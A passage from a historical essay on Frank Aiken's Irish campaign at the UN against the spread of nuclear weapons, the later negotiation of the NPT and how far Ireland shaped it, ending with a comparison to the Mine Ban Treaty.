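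Asian, African and Latin American members took an interest in Ireland from the start. Ireland's first delegate, Jack Conway, reported in December 1955 that the Arab-Asian and Latin American groups in particular expected Ireland to play an important part. Aiken then took positions that many of these members shared. He told the French that they could not hold on to Algeria, and argued in 1959 that the Assembly had a right to condemn apartheid in South Africa. By 1962 *The Economist* was joking about an "Afro-Irish Assembly".

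It is less clear that this won votes for the nuclear resolutions. The new African members that voted for the 1960 text had their own reasons to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons, especially after France tested a bomb in the Algerian Sahara. Hautecouverture says that Ireland failed to get three of its four co-sponsors, Japan, Mexico and Morocco, to speak in support during the debate. In any case, the governments that resisted Ireland's resolution in 1960 were in NATO, and some of them still had colonies.

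Ireland also had no nuclear programme to protect, so nobody could plausibly accuse it of writing an exception for itself. The American and Western proposals of 1957 had contained exceptions that suited the governments making them.

Ireland gave up nothing by renouncing a bomb it could not build, and it could not threaten to build one if the great powers refused to negotiate. Irish critics of the campaign argued that a country with no nuclear industry and no wish for nuclear weapons should leave the subject to the countries that had them.

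### The minister and his officials

Aiken was minister for external affairs from 1951 to 1954 and again from 1957 to 1969, according to University College Dublin's *Identity Statement for Frank Aiken*. His second term covered the whole campaign and the signing of the NPT, while the United States had three secretaries of state between 1958 and 1961. Because he stayed in office, Aiken could reuse a paragraph from a failed draft or remember which objection an American official had raised two years before.

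Aiken also did much of the work in person. In August 1959 he asked an American embassy official to call on him to receive the second revision of his draft, dated the day before, according to the US State Department's *Irish Draft Resolution on Nuclear Club Revision No 2* (1959). Lillis writes that Aiken gave more time to the UN than most other foreign ministers. People in Dublin called his ministry the "Department of the External Affair", and Seán Lemass, prime minister from 1959, supposedly called the UN Aiken's "playpen".

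The campaign drew Aiken's attention away from other business. Lillis, who joined the ministry in 1966, had the impression that Aiken took little interest in Ireland's application to join the European Economic Community, which by then mattered more to the government. A larger country could hardly have spared its foreign minister for so long. The campaign depended on both an unusual minister and a government with few other international commitments.

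Aiken's officials were few but capable. The ministry had set up a Political and United Nations Section in 1956, before he returned to office, under Conor Cruise O'Brien, a self-confident diplomat who favoured an independent line. Frederick Boland, in New York, was more cautious, and in his letter of November 1958 he reported that Aiken had misjudged his support. In 1960 Boland became president of the General Assembly with both American and Soviet backing, which is good evidence that both superpowers trusted him. The United States still abstained on Ireland's resolution that December.

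O'Brien's part is easy to exaggerate. He left in May 1961 to represent the UN secretary-general in Katanga, a province trying to break away from the Congo, and was still there while Seán Ronan negotiated the wording of Resolution 1665 in New York. The campaign could continue without its best-known official because several others knew the subject.

Sweden gave these officials a model. Hautecouverture reports that Ireland said it wanted to follow the Swedish line in diplomacy, which was reputed to be "independent, disinterested and honourable". Costello suggested in 1956 that Ireland might act as an interpreter between the United States and the rest of the West. *Extract from memorandum by John A. Costello* (1956) records that the Swedish minister in Dublin thought Ireland should interpret between West and East instead. O'Driscoll thinks that Aiken and O'Brien were also encouraged by Dag Hammarskjöld,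 the Swedish secretary-general of the UN, who supported an independent role for smaller states. In 1959 Dr Protitch, a senior member of Hammarskjöld's staff, told the Irish that he found their proposal helpful. This encouragement may have raised Irish ambitions, but there is no sign that it changed another government's vote.

### What independence cost

Aiken annoyed the United States a year before he raised the issue of the spread of nuclear weapons. In September 1957 he proposed that foreign forces draw back in central Europe, criticised French policy in Algeria, and voted to let the Assembly discuss whether Communist China should represent China at the UN. On 2 October the American ambassador, Scott McLeod, came to see him and the prime minister, Éamon de Valera, in Dublin. *Memorandum by Frank Aiken* (Aiken, 1957) records that McLeod read his complaints from typed notes. The Americans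 had counted on Ireland's "automatic support" at the UN and on advance notice of its proposals, and they wanted to know whether Ireland was abandoning that understanding.

Aiken answered that he had considered telling Washington about his plan for central Europe but had decided against it. He thought the Russians might just be willing to withdraw, but only if they did not suspect him of acting as a "stooge" of the American government. He had given two days' notice of his vote on China, and he resented that the Americans had then tried to change it through Cardinal Spellman, the Catholic archbishop of New York, instead of talking to him. According to Lillis, Spellman telephoned the Irish consul general and threatened to "raise the Devil" if Aiken voted for "Red China".

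This is Aiken's own account, and it is favorable to him. But he had a serious reason for not consulting the Americans, because the Soviets would have given less weight to a proposal that Washington had cleared in advance. From 1959, however, he sent the Americans early drafts of his nuclear resolutions, because he needed their votes and could not get them by surprise.

Attacks on Aiken at home peaked in the summer of 1959. In June, Brendan Corish of the Labour Party wanted the new prime minister, Lemass, to make Aiken drop his "middle of the road policy" and choose a side (Oireachtas, 1959). On 2 July, another opposition deputy compared Aiken's treatment of American interests to giving a box on the ear to John Foster Dulles, who had recently died (Oireachtas, 1959).

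The longest attack came five days later from Patrick McGilligan, a former minister for external affairs. In the Oireachtas' *Committee on Finance* (1959), he spent most of his speech on the China vote, quoting an Irish cardinal who called Aiken's performance at the UN "truly lamentable". He also counted the "nuclear club" among Aiken's gaffes and asked whether the minister liked having support from Warsaw. Aiken replied that he would be very glad to have it. Gerald Boland, a former minister from Aiken's party, accused the opposition of hypocrisy. But he also disagreed with Aiken about China and central Europe, because he thought Ireland's safety depended on a strong United States.

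O'Driscoll summarises the wider complaint, made inside and outside parliament, that "a tiny country" had no business commenting on matters that belonged to the great powers and would only lose friends by doing so. The complaint had some merit, since Ireland was relying on American protection without paying for it, and many Irish families had relatives in the United States.

Lemass had been in office for two weeks and did not usually speak in foreign affairs debates. He told the lower house that the government had discussed and approved Aiken's positions beforehand (Dáil Éireann, 1959). He argued that small countries needed the UN and the rule of law, and that the Assembly could not refuse to discuss a threat to peace merely because a great power objected. He also thought Aiken's conduct was increasing Irish influence. But he added that Ireland must not ignore the interests of friendly states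 and must consider whether the time was right to raise an issue.

This careful defence left Lemass room to restrain his minister later. He did not do so, even after January 1961, when his deputy, MacEntee, advised dropping the nuclear proposal.

### Why Sweden, Canada, India and Poland did not lead

Sweden belonged to no alliance and had much more scientific authority than Ireland, but in 1958 it had not yet decided whether to build a bomb. A rule against new nuclear states would have closed that option. When Sweden sponsored a resolution in 1961, most NATO members opposed it because of its clause on hosting foreign weapons.

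Canada was a skilled sponsor. In 1955 it had arranged the deal that brought Ireland and fifteen other states into the UN, with 27 co-sponsors and the agreement of both superpowers. Canada could therefore lead at the UN as a NATO member, but its membership made it harder to lead on the spread of nuclear weapons. Hautecouverture reports that in 1958 Canada opposed a complete ban on transfers ahead of any disarmament agreement, because it did not want to weaken the alliance's defences. It later voted for the 1960 resolution against American wishes.

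India could claim to have raised the problem first, but it wanted the nuclear powers to accept limits too. It criticised Ireland's 1959 draft for not restricting those powers' weapons production. Western governments also suspected India of leaning towards Moscow. In November 1956 it had voted with the Soviet bloc against a resolution calling for UN-supervised elections in Hungary.

Poland's plan for a nuclear-weapon-free zone would have removed American warheads from West Germany, and NATO governments treated it as a Soviet proposal regardless of its merits. Even a proposal that only resembled Poland's was at a disadvantage, as Aiken found when McGilligan brought up Warsaw.

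### Was Aiken a norm entrepreneur?

Political scientists would call Aiken a "norm entrepreneur". In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink used the term for people who start the spread of a norm, meaning a shared expectation about proper behaviour, among states. One of their examples is Henry Dunant, the Swiss businessman who campaigned for the protection of wounded soldiers and helped found the Red Cross.

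Finnemore and Sikkink divided the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, norm entrepreneurs name a problem, describe it in a way that makes the old behaviour look wrong, and persuade a first group of states. If enough states join, the norm reaches a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink thought this rarely happened before about a third of all states had adopted the norm, and that some states counted for more than others because the norm could not achieve its purpose without them. In the second stage, a cascade, other states follow largely because they want to be respectable members of international society. In the third, states internalise the norm and stop thinking of it as a choice.

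Aiken fits the first stage well. He got the spread of nuclear weapons onto the Assembly's agenda as a subject separate from the rest of disarmament, and he kept describing it as a danger to everyone. Norm entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from, and he had both a foreign ministry and the UN. Finnemore and Sikkink stressed conviction and empathy as motives. Aiken had plenty of conviction, but Hautecouverture argues that he also wanted to raise Ireland's status, and Lemass openly counted influence as a benefit. Aiken still counts as a norm entrepreneur with these mixed motives.

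The later stages are harder to find. In 1958, 37 of 81 members voted for Ireland's single paragraph, which is 46 percent and well over a third. But most of them had no prospect of building a bomb, and they were only agreeing that a danger existed, so the vote count is little help in working out when the norm tipped. The states that mattered most were the nuclear powers and those close to joining them. And 22 governments that had voted yes in 1959 abstained in 1960, the opposite of what happens in a cascade.

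The pledges also differed from the norms that Finnemore and Sikkink mainly had in mind. A state can give women the vote without waiting for its neighbours, but Sweden had good reason to ask what other countries would do before it gave up the option of building a bomb. The Irish proposal assigned different duties to nuclear and non-nuclear states, so one group could not just copy the other. Concern for reputation affected governments, but only enough to get abstentions. American consent also depended on the wording and on a new administration.

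### Conditions for a sponsor

Ireland's success cannot prove that any condition was necessary, because no state ran the same campaign without it. In the list below, a condition is "well supported" if there is good evidence that it affected the campaign, and "weakly supported" if it plausibly mattered but could have made little difference.

1. The sponsor is outside the alliances whose weapons the rule would affect. Well supported. The United States could press Britain through NATO in 1960 but could not stop Ireland. Canada's vote that year shows that an ally could also resist, at least when someone else was the sponsor.
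2. The most important holder regards the sponsor as a friend. Well supported. American officials kept reading and commenting on Irish drafts even when they opposed them, while NATO governments distrusted a Polish plan from the start.
3. The sponsor needs no exemption for itself. Weakly supported. It protected Ireland from a charge of self-interest, but no government is on record as voting yes for that reason, and it left Ireland with nothing to bargain with.
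4. New and non-aligned states respect the sponsor. Weakly supported. Many of them voted for the resolutions, but they might have done so for another sponsor, and they were not the main obstacle.
5. A senior politician stays with the subject for years and attends in person. Well supported. Aiken brought the proposal back after the withdrawal of 1958 and the American reversal of 1960, and handled much of the lobbying himself.
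6. A few skilled officials can negotiate the text. Well supported. Ronan's soundings in 1961 produced wording that both blocs accepted, after O'Brien had left.
7. The head of government tolerates criticism from allies and at home. Well supported. Aiken faced attacks from the American ambassador, the church, the opposition and a cabinet colleague, and he could not have continued if Lemass had told him to stop.
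8. The UN leadership and a respected state encourage the sponsor. Weakly supported. Hammarskjöld and the Swedish example seem to have given the Irish confidence, but there is little to show that they won votes.

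## From resolution to treaty, and how much of the treaty Ireland caused

The Irish Resolution of 1961 called for an international agreement but did not say who should negotiate it. The task fell to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee (ENDC), which began work in Geneva in March 1962 under American and Soviet co-chairs. Each bloc had five seats, though France never took its seat. The other eight went to Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic. Ireland was not a member. The committee took six years to produce the NPT.

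### Ireland leaves the bargaining to others

The United States wanted Ireland on the committee, but Aiken declined the seat. In his chapter for Lottaz and Iwama's *Neutral Europe and the Creation of the Nonproliferation Regime*, O'Driscoll explains that the Irish foreign ministry was short of money and staff and had no disarmament section. A few good officials had been enough for an annual campaign in New York, but not for years of detailed talks in Geneva. Aiken had his diplomats lobby the committee's members instead. According to the historian Jonathan Hunt's chapter in the same book, they told Nigerian officials that supporting the Irish Resolution would bring Nigeria "great prestige".

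Aiken also thought the nuclear powers should settle the details. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Extract from Memo. for Govt. dated 13/11/1964* (1964), from a memorandum to the Irish cabinet, describes two chances Ireland had to take the lead again. In July 1964 the African states, meeting in Cairo, called for an international conference to conclude an agreement, but the Irish government preferred to leave the initiative to the nuclear powers and the ENDC. In October India asked Ireland and Sweden to help it put "non-proliferation of nuclear weapons" on the Assembly's agenda. Both countries declined because India had not shown them its draft.

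Meanwhile, both superpowers had included a rule against dissemination in their 1962 plans for general disarmament, but they drew on different resolutions. Sokolski points out in *What Does the History of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Tell Us* that the American plan used the Irish phrase about not "relinquishing control". The Soviet plan used the Swedish idea that states should refuse to host another country's nuclear weapons.

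Sixty-two governments answered the inquiry that Sweden's resolution had called for, and most of them wanted particular neighbours, or their whole region, to promise to do without nuclear weapons too. Their answers support Aiken's case for an agreement.

### The deadlock over the Multilateral Force

According to the cabinet memorandum, there was "no real progress" in Geneva in 1962 and 1963. In 1964 the delegates debated seriously, taking the Irish Resolution as their starting point, but stalled over the Multilateral Force (MLF), the proposed NATO fleet. The United States and Britain argued that they could set up the fleet consistently with the resolution, and that a treaty would bind the fleet to its terms. The Soviet Union replied that the fleet and a treaty were incompatible. Polish and Romanian delegates asked for an interpretation of the resolution to settle this. Irish officials suspected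 that the Soviet Union was less interested in a definition than in stopping the fleet.

Aiken was in a good position to say what the resolution meant, but he declined to. He called the fleet "a hypothetical proposition" and said only that allies should not make arrangements that breached the resolution. Since American law still gave the president control of the weapons, he thought governments should press for a treaty at once instead of arguing about something that might never happen. This was prudent, because either answer would have lost him the support of one superpower, but it left the meaning of "control" unsettled. Both superpowers had been able to accept the word in 1961 while disagreeing about what it allowed, but a treaty could not work with that disagreement unresolved.

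The memorandum also contains some of the best evidence for Ireland's influence. During the 1964 British election campaign, Prime Minister Alec Douglas-Home announced that Britain and the United States had drafted the outline of a treaty. The State Department confirmed this, and the draft was reportedly based on the Irish Resolution. Three years after Aiken's campaign ended, Western governments were still citing his text, and Eastern governments wanted it interpreted.

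### China's test and the rival drafts of 1965

China tested its first nuclear weapon on 16 October 1964. O'Driscoll writes that the test turned American attention back to the spread of nuclear weapons and led to a report to President Lyndon Johnson by a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense. In January 1965 Gilpatric advised Johnson to make nonproliferation a strategic priority, which meant retreating from the MLF. America's European partners had never been enthusiastic about the fleet, and eventually even West Germany lost interest.

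Johnson did not drop the idea immediately. William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, reported how strongly the Soviets opposed it, but Dean Rusk and his deputy, George Ball, persuaded Johnson to keep the option open. As a result, the treaty drafts the two superpowers put forward in 1965 differed widely.

The American draft of August would have barred nuclear states from transferring weapons into the *national* control of another state. It would also have barred any step that increased the number of states and organisations with independent power to use nuclear weapons. It would have allowed a NATO fleet with an American veto. It would probably also have allowed a European force that decided by majority vote, if Britain or France gave up its own weapons to join, because that number would not have risen.

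The Soviet draft of September would have banned giving non-nuclear states any part in owning, controlling or using nuclear weapons, whether directly or through a group of states. That would have ruled out the fleet. The ban also covered allied soldiers serving under a joint command, so it threatened NATO's existing nuclear sharing.

### Resolution 2028

While the superpowers argued, the eight members from outside the blocs agreed on a position of their own. In September 1965 they submitted two memoranda in Geneva. One said that a nonproliferation treaty was "not an end in itself but only a means to an end", and that steps to halt the arms race and reduce nuclear stocks should accompany or follow it. The other asked for a ban on all nuclear tests. In November the General Assembly adopted their principles, without opposition, as Resolution 2028. A treaty should:

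- have no loopholes through which any state could spread nuclear weapons, directly or indirectly
- contain "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear states
- be a step towards general disarmament and, in particular, nuclear disarmament
- include workable provisions to make it effective
- leave groups of states free to set up nuclear-weapon-free zones

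Aiken could have agreed with all of these principles as hopes. But he had spent three years arguing that a rule against dissemination should not wait for disarmament, and the second and third principles gave non-nuclear states grounds to demand something in return for signing.

The principles were still milder than some of the eight wanted. India's delegate, V. C. Trivedi, had argued in August that a treaty should apply to the states already producing nuclear weapons before it applied to those that might start. Hunt reads the resolution as diluting that position, because it accepted the idea of a rule against new nuclear states. The resolution therefore continued Ireland's work on such a rule, but attached more conditions to it.

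### How the superpowers settled Articles I and II

Yoko Iwama's chapter in Lottaz and Iwama describes how the fleet lost its purpose. Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, proposed giving the allies information and a say in nuclear planning instead of a share in the weapons. NATO set up its Nuclear Planning Group to do this at the end of 1966. Once the United States had another way to reassure West Germany, it no longer needed a treaty that allowed a jointly owned force.

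In the autumn of 1966 American and Soviet negotiators privately worked out the core of the treaty. Under it, nuclear states would not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever", which ruled out a transfer to an alliance as well as to a single country. In return the Soviet Union stopped demanding language against the American warheads already in Europe. The United States maintained that the treaty did not cover aircraft and missiles without their warheads, or weapons that stayed under American control on an ally's territory.

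"Transfer" was also the word India's delegate had asked for in 1961. It left less room than "relinquish" for an ally to share control.

Semyon Tsarapkin, the Soviet negotiator in Geneva, had told Foster that other countries were exploiting the differences between the two superpowers. If the two agreed, he said, "everybody else would have no choice but to fall in line". He was mostly right about Articles I and II, which changed little after the superpowers settled them. But other countries did not simply fall in line on the rest of the treaty, which took another eighteen months.

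### What the non-nuclear states got in return

On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the treaty. They left Article III, on inspection, blank because they had not agreed on it, and mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Walt Rostow, the US national security adviser, told President Johnson that "the game" would now "move to the non-nuclear powers".

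#### The Mexican amendments

Mexico made the most successful proposals. It had just led the negotiations for the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America, so it had experience with this kind of treaty. On 19 September 1967 its delegate, Jorge Castañeda, asked for four changes.

The superpower draft already recognised a right to peaceful nuclear energy, a clause that American diplomats traced to Tlatelolco. Castañeda wanted to add a duty for technically advanced states to help the others, and this became part of Article IV. He also asked for an international service to provide nuclear explosions for engineering projects such as canals and harbours, a use the United States was then promoting. Because the devices were, as he conceded, "nothing other than nuclear bombs", non-nuclear states could not be allowed to have their own and would need someone else's. His proposal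 led to Article V, which proved worthless because the technique never became useful.

His third change moved disarmament out of the preamble and into the body of the treaty, as Article VI. Nuclear states now had to negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and disarm, although they did not have to succeed or finish by any date. Castañeda called this "an imperfect obligation", but he thought it was more than a statement of intention. His last change moved the right to form nuclear-weapon-free zones from the preamble into what became Article VII.

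#### Demands that failed or got less

Sweden's delegate, Alva Myrdal, wanted a complete test ban and a halt to producing nuclear material for weapons. She argued that these measures would prevent new nuclear states just as effectively as a nonproliferation pledge, and would also limit the existing ones. In 1967 she called it a "riddle" why the great powers preferred the pledge alone. They probably did so because it required them to give up much less. Sweden got neither measure, and Myrdal later described Article VI as a "promissory note".

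She also wanted inspectors to visit civilian nuclear plants in every country. Article III requires only the non-nuclear states to accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), although the United States and Britain offered in December 1967 to open their civilian plants too. West Germany and Japan worried that inspectors would steal their industrial secrets. The negotiators therefore promised that inspection would not hamper a country's economic or technological development. They also let the members of Euratom, the Western European nuclear organisation, negotiate with the IAEA as a group.

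Italy had suggested that non-nuclear states renounce nuclear weapons only for a limited time, so that they could press the nuclear powers when the period ended. The negotiators gave the treaty a term of 25 years, after which its members would decide how long to extend it. Any member could also withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Nigeria's proposal to add an explicit right to leave if the disarmament aims "were being frustrated" was refused.

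India wanted protection against China. In February 1967 L. K. Jha, an adviser to Indira Gandhi, visited Moscow, Paris, London and Washington to ask for a guarantee. The nuclear powers offered a Security Council resolution promising to act if a nuclear state attacked or threatened a non-nuclear member of the NPT. The promise was weak because any permanent member could veto the action. India stayed out of the treaty.

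#### The last bargaining in New York

In spring 1968 the superpowers needed the General Assembly's approval for the treaty. Latin America had 24 votes and Africa had 32, and many of their governments were doubtful. The American ambassador thought there were 80 reliable votes, and his Soviet counterpart thought there were 60. Alfonso García Robles, Mexico's deputy foreign minister, told them that a few more changes to the treaty would bring the total above 100.

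They accepted most of his changes, including stronger wording on the exchange of nuclear equipment and materials. They refused to mention the "manufacture and perfection" of existing weapons in Article VI, because that would have come close to a freeze on their own arsenals. On 12 June the Assembly commended the treaty by more than 90 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The sponsors had replaced "endorse" with "commend" so that a government could vote yes without committing to sign.

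Aiken took no part in this bargaining and advised against prolonging it. He told the First Committee in May that members should "put progress before perfection", borrowing the phrase from the Canadian foreign minister. Documents in the Wilson Center essay show that the Irish government did not want to delay the treaty over finer points once the superpowers had agreed. Ireland was therefore not among the small and middle states that improved the terms. If those states had all taken Aiken's advice in 1967, the treaty might have had no disarmament article.

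The NPT opened for signature in Washington, London and Moscow on 1 July 1968, and Aiken went to Moscow to sign it. *Disarmament and Non-Proliferation*, from Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, says that he was invited to sign first in recognition of Ireland's pioneering role, and that Ireland was the first country to sign. Lottaz and Iwama, in their introduction, name Finland as the first signatory. The invitation shows that the treaty's sponsors wanted to honour Ireland, but it is weak evidence of how much Ireland did to bring the treaty about.

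### The Irish Resolution beside the treaty

| Article of the NPT | What the Irish Resolution had | What changed, and who wanted it | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: promises of the nuclear states | Not to relinquish control of the weapons or transmit information for making them | The superpowers banned any transfer, to any recipient, and any help to a non-nuclear state in making or acquiring the weapons | The United States gave up the MLF; the Soviet Union tolerated American warheads in Europe |
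| II: promises of the non-nuclear states | Not to make the weapons or acquire control of them | The superpowers added all nuclear explosives, and a ban on seeking help to make them | Non-nuclear states gave up peaceful explosives of their own |
| III: inspection | A phrase in the preamble | The superpowers made it binding on non-nuclear states; West Germany, Japan and others limited it | Less intrusive inspection |
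| IV: peaceful nuclear energy | Nothing | Mexico added a duty to help | Nuclear suppliers had to share technology |
| V: peaceful explosions | Nothing | Mexico | A promised service that nobody needed |
| VI: disarmament | Nothing | Mexico, with support from Sweden, India and others | A promise to negotiate, without a deadline |
| VII: nuclear-weapon-free zones | Nothing | Mexico | Very little |
| VIII to X: reviews, definition of a nuclear state, length and withdrawal | Nothing | The superpowers, with pressure from Italy and others | Members could review the treaty and leave it |

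Articles I and II of the treaty contain Ireland's bargain but keep hardly any of its phrases intact. The clearest exception is "manufacture or otherwise acquire". The treaty's ban on help is much wider than the resolution's ban on passing on information. But like the resolution, the treaty does not expressly forbid one non-nuclear state to help another build a bomb.

The Irish Resolution had left open which states counted as nuclear. Article IX settled this by defining a nuclear state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Aiken had wanted to limit the number to four, but, as Hunt notes in *The Nuclear Club*, this definition recognised China as a nuclear state alongside the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France.

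Sokolski calls Articles I and II the "Irish" articles and argues that they conflict with most of the others. On the Irish view, preventing the spread of nuclear weapons made every country safer, so no country needed anything in return. From 1965 most non-nuclear states treated the bomb as something they had a right to, and the treaty offered them technology and a promise of disarmament in return for giving it up. This reading is useful because it explains why the treaty's members still disagree about what they owe each other. But it draws the contrast too sharply in Aiken's case, since in 1965 he urged the nuclear powers to give non-nuclear states security guarantees.

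### What the historians disagree about

O'Driscoll makes the strongest claim for Ireland. He thinks it is appropriate to call Aiken the "father of the NPT", because Aiken put the subject on the international agenda and proposed the outline of the solution. In 1964 the negotiators in Geneva were arguing about what an Irish text meant, which supports his point about the outline.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain the treaty very differently in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). They argue that the superpowers acted like a cartel. The United States had seen its ally France get the bomb and become harder to manage, and the Soviet Union had seen the same happen with China. Each wanted to prevent more of this, but stopping an ally took considerable effort, and a superpower that did it alone might give its rival an advantage. So they agreed to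 do it together. Since they lacked the resources to coerce every state, they also needed a bargain that most would accept voluntarily.

As evidence, Coe and Vaynman document cooperation between the superpowers during the negotiations. They also find support for their predictions in a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke its rules.

The historian Leopoldo Nuti accepts that the superpowers cooperated but doubts that France and China were the main reason. In a review in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), he gives more weight to Soviet fears about West Germany. He also argues that once each superpower could destroy the other, both needed to stabilise Europe. The deadlock over the MLF fits his account well, because the dispute was about West Germany and continued for two years after China's test. But like Coe and Vaynman,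 he places the decisive motives in Washington and Moscow.

Hunt's view falls between these positions. His dissertation, *Into the bargain*, rejects explanations based on superpower dominance, better relations between the superpowers, or the danger of the weapons alone. His later chapter credits neutral and non-aligned states with the "initial spark" and much of the final text. He also concludes that the absence of a test ban and a freeze shows the limits of their influence.

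These accounts conflict less than they seem to. O'Driscoll mainly explains where the proposal came from, while Coe and Vaynman explain why two powerful governments turned it into law. O'Driscoll himself writes that the final steps came only after the Chinese test, when the United States gave up the MLF. Aiken would have agreed, since he always thought the superpowers' consent mattered most. The cartel theory also allows Ireland some influence, because the superpowers needed terms that other states would accept without being forced, and every member of the Assembly had already let the Irish terms pass.

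### If Ireland had not acted

Without Ireland, the least likely outcome is that there would have been no treaty at all. American officials had written down both pledges in 1957. The Soviet Union wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from West Germany, and Iwama describes Britain, newly established as a nuclear power, working to keep the number of nuclear powers small. Other states could also have sponsored a treaty. Sweden had its own resolution in 1961, the African states called for a conference in 1964, and India put the subject back on the Assembly's agenda that October without Irish help.

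It is more plausible that the treaty would have come later without Ireland, but probably not by much. From 1962 to 1966 the main obstacle was the proposed NATO nuclear fleet (the MLF), and the Irish Resolution did not remove it. Once the United States decided to do without the fleet, the superpowers settled Articles I and II within months. Without an Irish text to start from, they could have used an American one. The best evidence that the resolution sped up the treaty is that in 1964 the United States felt obliged to argue that the fleet complied with it. That may have made the fleet slightly harder to defend, but the allies' lack of interest and the Chinese test seem to have mattered much more.

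The most likely difference is in the treaty's content. Until 1961 the United States insisted that a rule against dissemination belonged in a wider disarmament agreement. In 1965 Sweden and India also wanted to tie the rule to other measures, but for the opposite reason, which was to restrain the nuclear powers. Between those dates the whole Assembly had accepted the Irish Resolution, which asked for a separate agreement. Without that precedent, the non-nuclear states would have had a better case for including a test ban or a halt to weapons production in the treaty. They might have got a stricter treaty, or the superpowers might have abandoned the negotiations.

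Without Ireland, Sweden's resolution, with its clause about refusing to host foreign weapons, might also have become the Assembly's main text on the subject. India argued in 1964 for a treaty based on both resolutions, and Irish officials saw the Swedish one as a serious difficulty. With only the Swedish text behind it, the non-aligned group would have been closer to the Soviet position on American warheads, and NATO would have resisted harder.

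So Ireland's most probable effect was to make the treaty narrower and easier for the nuclear powers to accept. This is a judgement about what would have happened without Ireland, and the evidence is indirect. But it fits the way Ireland consistently removed from its text whatever a great power would not accept.

Even if Ireland deserved much of the credit for the treaty, it would not necessarily deserve as much for there being only nine nuclear states. In his Asterisk essay, Robichaud compares the early NPT to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". Suppliers tightened their export rules only after India's test in 1974, and inspectors got stronger powers in the 1990s, after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. Iwama thinks American pressure and promises of protection were probably decisive in keeping allies such as West Germany and Japan from building the bomb. Japan signed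 the NPT in 1970 but did not ratify it until 1976.

### The treaty in 2026

The NPT has about 190 members. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty's 25-year term ended in 1995, when non-nuclear states could demand more disarmament in exchange for an extension. *A subtle call to greatness* describes how the American delegation outmanoeuvred a large majority of the members and got the treaty extended indefinitely and without conditions. The extension removed the pressure that Italy had wanted to preserve.

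Members still meet every five years or so to review the treaty, but they find it hard to agree. The 2015 conference ended without an agreed document, which the Irish government called "a matter of great regret," according to the Oireachtas record. The 2022 conference failed when Russia objected to the final text. Members scheduled the next one for April and May 2026.

Rivalry between the largest nuclear powers is probably a greater danger to the treaty than a failed conference. In January 2026 the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warned that an arms race between the United States, Russia and China would weaken nonproliferation everywhere. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired the following month. If Coe and Vaynman are right that the NPT depends on the superpowers enforcing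 it together, the other members cannot easily keep it working without them.

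## Later treaties begun by small states, with and without the great powers

Ireland's success is a single case, but groups of small and middle states have tried to start new weapons rules several times since the Cold War. Three of their campaigns are worth comparing with Ireland's because they had similar sponsors. Ireland took part in all three, and Austria, which also belongs to the European Union but not to NATO, was prominent in each.

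| | Leading sponsors | What it asks of states that have the weapons | Great powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT (1968) | Ireland, at the start | Not to pass them on, and to negotiate on disarmament | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain joined at once, France and China in 1992 |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Canada, Austria, Norway and others | To stop using them and destroy their stocks | Britain and France joined; the United States, Russia and China did not |
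| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa | To destroy them | None joined |
| Autonomous weapons (no treaty yet) | Austria and a changing group of co-sponsors | To accept bans and limits that nobody has yet agreed | The United States and Russia oppose a binding treaty |

### The Mine Ban Treaty

Anti-personnel mines stay in the ground after a war and explode when someone steps on them. In 1995 and 1996 governments tried to restrict them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, but the rules they agreed on still allowed most mines. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa a year later and sign a treaty banning the mines completely. Austria wrote the first draft, Norway hosted the final negotiations,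 and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of private groups, pressed governments to take part.

The organisers worked outside the UN so that no single government could block them. In 1961 Ireland had removed whatever a great power would not accept from its resolution, but this time the other governments refused the exceptions the United States asked for, above all for the mines defending South Korea. The United States did not sign, and neither did Russia or China.

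The treaty took effect in 1999. By late 2025 it bound 166 states, which may not use, stockpile, make or transfer the mines and must clear contaminated land, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Landmine casualties hit four year high as states exit ban treaty* (2025).

The best evidence that the Mine Ban Treaty worked is the destruction of stockpiles. Landmine Monitor (2025), the landmine campaign's annual survey, counts 94 members that have finished destroying theirs, more than 55 million mines in all. Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines by many years, and 62 members keep some mines for training. Twelve states outside the treaty, including China, Russia and Singapore, still make mines or have not ruled out making them. According to the survey, only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be actively producing or developing them.

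The record on use is worse. Russia has laid mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022, and Myanmar's army has used more of them in the past two years, though neither country is a member. There are also growing signs that Ukraine, a member, has used them. Thailand has accused Cambodia of laying mines on their disputed border, and Cambodia denies it. Armed groups used mines in ten member states.

Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that at least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020. The lowest total on record was about 3,500, in 2013. These totals are a poor measure of the treaty's effect because they include casualties from unexploded shells and improvised devices. In 2024 improvised mines caused 2,077 casualties and factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540, though the number from factory-made mines had tripled in four years.

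The treaty's influence on the United States is hard to judge. American forces hardly used anti-personnel mines for decades after the 1991 Gulf War, and supporters often credit the stigma the treaty created. But the United States had stopped exporting the mines in 1992, five years before the treaty. In November and December 2024 it announced two transfers of mines to Ukraine, apparently abandoning that policy.

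#### The European withdrawals

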